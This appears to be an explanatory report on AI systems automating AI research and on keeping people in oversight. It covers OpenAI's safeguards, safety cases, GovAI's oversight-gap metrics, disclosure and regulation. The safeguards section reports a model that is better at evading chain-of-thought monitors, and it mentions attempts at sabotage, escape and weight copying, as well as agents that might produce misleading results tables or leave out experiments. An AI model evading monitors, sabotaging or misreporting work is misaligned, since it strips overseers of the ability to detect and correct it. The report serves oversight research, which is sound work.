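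OpenAI rates each model separately, but a laboratory can run many copies of a cheap one. Suppose Astra solves a research task in 50% of attempts and Sol in 30%, and five attempts by Sol cost the same as one by Astra. If the attempts are independent and a program can recognise a correct answer, at least one of Sol's five succeeds 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). For the same money, the model below the threshold is then more useful than the one above it. (The success rates are invented.)

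Extra attempts work only where the answers are easy to check. If Sol proposes five research directions and nobody can tell which is best, they help much less. Rating models one at a time is therefore more reasonable for judging research direction than for engineering, which OpenAI's tests mostly measure. For engineering, it would make sense to test what a model can do with a fixed budget as well as in one attempt.

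### Safeguards after the rating

Before letting its own staff use Astra more widely for coding, OpenAI tested the model's behaviour, isolated its research environments better and built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them, according to Infobae. Part of this extends earlier practice, since OpenAI already monitored GPT-6 Astra for misalignment whenever the model used tools. OpenAI also made it harder for outsiders to train models on its models' answers without permission. Such training could pass some of Astra's abilities to developers with weaker safeguards.

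Monitoring depends partly on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. Thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read this reasoning. Monitors with access to both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, but thezvi expects that reading the reasoning will soon become much less useful. Thezvi also doubts that OpenAI's safeguards would be enough in the situations where they matter most.

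These measures do more to stop an agent from misusing its access than from spoiling research. Control Room could halt an agent that tries to copy model weights, but it would have trouble detecting a misleading table of results or a missing experiment.

### Safety cases and the pace of training

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases for large training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Making one before training is useful when AI systems have helped prepare the run, because the developer can still remove a faulty dataset or grader before it affects the new model.

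The hard part is finding evidence that doesn't come from the agents whose work is in doubt. One option is for people to repeat a sample of that work. In an invented example, agents chose 30 of the changes in a training recipe, and three of those are harmful. If people test ten of the 30 from scratch, chosen at random, they have a 28% chance of missing all three. Testing 20 lowers the chance to 3% but repeats two-thirds of the work. Reviewers could do better by concentrating on the changes that would do the most damage if they were wrong, such as new graders.

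Under a safety case of this kind, an AI system could direct the research and choose all 30 changes, and people would only need enough independent evidence to approve the run. But the safety case could become a formality if an agent writes the argument and a manager signs it.

OpenAI has shown that a company can hold back training to improve its safeguards. In August 2026, it delayed its larger reinforcement learning runs while it set stricter safety and security requirements. It made this decision alone and restarted the runs on 28 August, when it judged that the requirements were in place.

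In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for companies to coordinate on the pace of progress, and for governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Evaluators inside a company could see whether its researchers weigh the evidence or just approve what AI agents suggest. The other two steps concern how fast AI improves, and would apply whether people or AI systems direct the research.

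### What companies could disclose

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, proposes metrics for tracking how much research is done by AI and whether people can keep up. It focuses on the "oversight gap", the difference between the amount of oversight that research needs and the amount it gets. Oversight here means both understanding the work and using that understanding to control it.

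The gap can grow even while oversight improves. Suppose a laboratory's work needs 400 hours of review a week and gets 300, leaving a gap of 100 hours. Agents then double the amount of work, so it needs 800 hours at the old pace. Better tools let reviewers do the equivalent of 450 hours. The reviewers are now getting through half as much again, but the gap has grown to 350 hours. (The numbers are invented.)

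Automation could also shrink the gap. Chan and colleagues point out that agents leave detailed logs and that companies can monitor them continuously, which would be impractical or unacceptable with human staff. Researchers who no longer write routine code could spend the time on oversight, but they could also spend it making models more capable, which would create more work to oversee.

Several of the metrics bear on who directs research.

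| Metric | What it could reveal | Where Chan and colleagues would start |
|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI systems influence the choices that matter most | Companies track it and report it to governments in confidence |
| Researchers' use of their time | Whether people still examine results or mostly approve them | Companies track it, with time-tracking software from third parties |
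| Reviews of how well past oversight worked | How many mistakes got past the people checking | Companies, though this takes the most effort |
| Lists of what AI systems may do | Whether an agent can launch experiments or change training code without asking | Companies track it |
| Distribution of compute | How much processing goes to each kind of work | Companies report it to governments in confidence, and outsiders estimate it |

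Chan and colleagues recommend using the metrics together because none of them is reliable alone. If a company used AI for more of its important decisions and also found more defects in AI-produced work, that would be worrying. If it used AI for more decisions but didn't find more defects, the result would be harder to interpret, because the AI systems might be making good decisions or people might be missing more of their mistakes.

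They also suggest that companies compare how much AI speeds up safety research with how much it speeds up their other research. Staff surveys are one of the easier ways to do this, but they rely on people's estimates of their own productivity, which have often been inaccurate. A controlled trial comparing people with and without AI would be more convincing but take much more work.

Sarma and colleagues at RAND identify similar gaps. Laboratories do not systematically report what share of their research is automated or how much compute goes to experiments that AI systems direct. The compute figure would be the most direct public measure of AI-directed research. It would need a careful definition, because an agent might choose an experiment and launch it from a researcher's account, and the experiment would then be recorded as the researcher's.

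Toner and colleagues divide useful indicators into measures of general ability, benchmarks for AI research, and signs of what is happening inside companies. Outsiders can collect much of the first two without a company's help. The signs from inside companies matter most for judging who directs research, but only the companies can supply them.

More data might not settle the disagreement over forecasts, but disclosure would still help with the danger that most concerned Toner and colleagues, that research speeds up enormously in secret and outsiders find out only when the resulting systems start to affect the world. With disclosure, outsiders could notice the speedup even if they disagreed about what would follow.

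### What the law covers

Governments have done little so far about automated AI research specifically. In January 2026, Toner and colleagues found that a few early laws required AI developers to be more open, but none focused on indicators of research automation. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is partly relevant because it requires large developers to assess the risk of catastrophe from their internal use of models and send the state summaries of those assessments. They don't have to report how much of their research AI does or who chooses what to research.

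Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could set up confidential reporting and publish totals for the whole industry. Officials would see each company's figures without showing competitors how any one company divides its compute or how far its agents can be trusted. But the public would see only the totals, and could not tell whether one laboratory was moving much faster than the others.

Chan and colleagues also mention that governments may require a minimum level of human involvement in AI research. The effect of such a rule would depend heavily on its wording. If a person had to approve every experiment, staff might sign forms they had barely read. If only large training runs needed approval, inspectors could ask what the approver had read, whether anyone had repeated the important experiments, and how often the laboratory had rejected an agent's plan.

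### The case against slowing down

Toner and colleagues expect competition to push companies to automate quickly, even if they dislike the loss of human oversight. A laboratory that is six months ahead can spend two of those months checking its agents' work and keep its lead, but one that is level with its rival would fall behind. If the rival is also less careful, the delay might make the world less safe. This is a stronger argument against one laboratory slowing down alone than against a limit that binds everyone, which is why coordination is central to Amodei's proposal.

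An agreement would need a way to catch companies that break it. Inspectors can count chips and measure electricity, but they cannot see whether a person or an AI system chose an experiment, so a promise to keep people in charge of research would be among the hardest to verify.

Limits on computing are easier to check, but they become looser over time. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, then after two years a laboratory can train a model within a fixed compute limit that would have required nine times as much compute at the start. To hold capability steady, the limit would have to fall by about two-thirds each year. AI systems that made training more efficient would loosen the limit faster, and much of the research on efficiency can be done in small experiments that inspectors are less likely to notice.

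Delay would also postpone benefits. Chan and colleagues note that automated research could bring forward useful technology, including tools for defence. For example, AI systems that predict attacks could make it safer to give the public access to other powerful models. If automation speeds up forecasting more than weapons development, slowing automation would leave people less protected at each stage.

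Safety work could fall behind if automation speeds it up less than other AI research. Institutions also need years to understand and respond to a technology, and faster research does not give them more time. Chan and colleagues add that governments frightened by rapid progress might impose broad or unenforceable restrictions, though they might also act sooner.

The benefits of faster AI research depend on which research speeds up, and a laboratory has some control over that. For example, it could let agents work more freely on tools for testing and defence than on large training runs.
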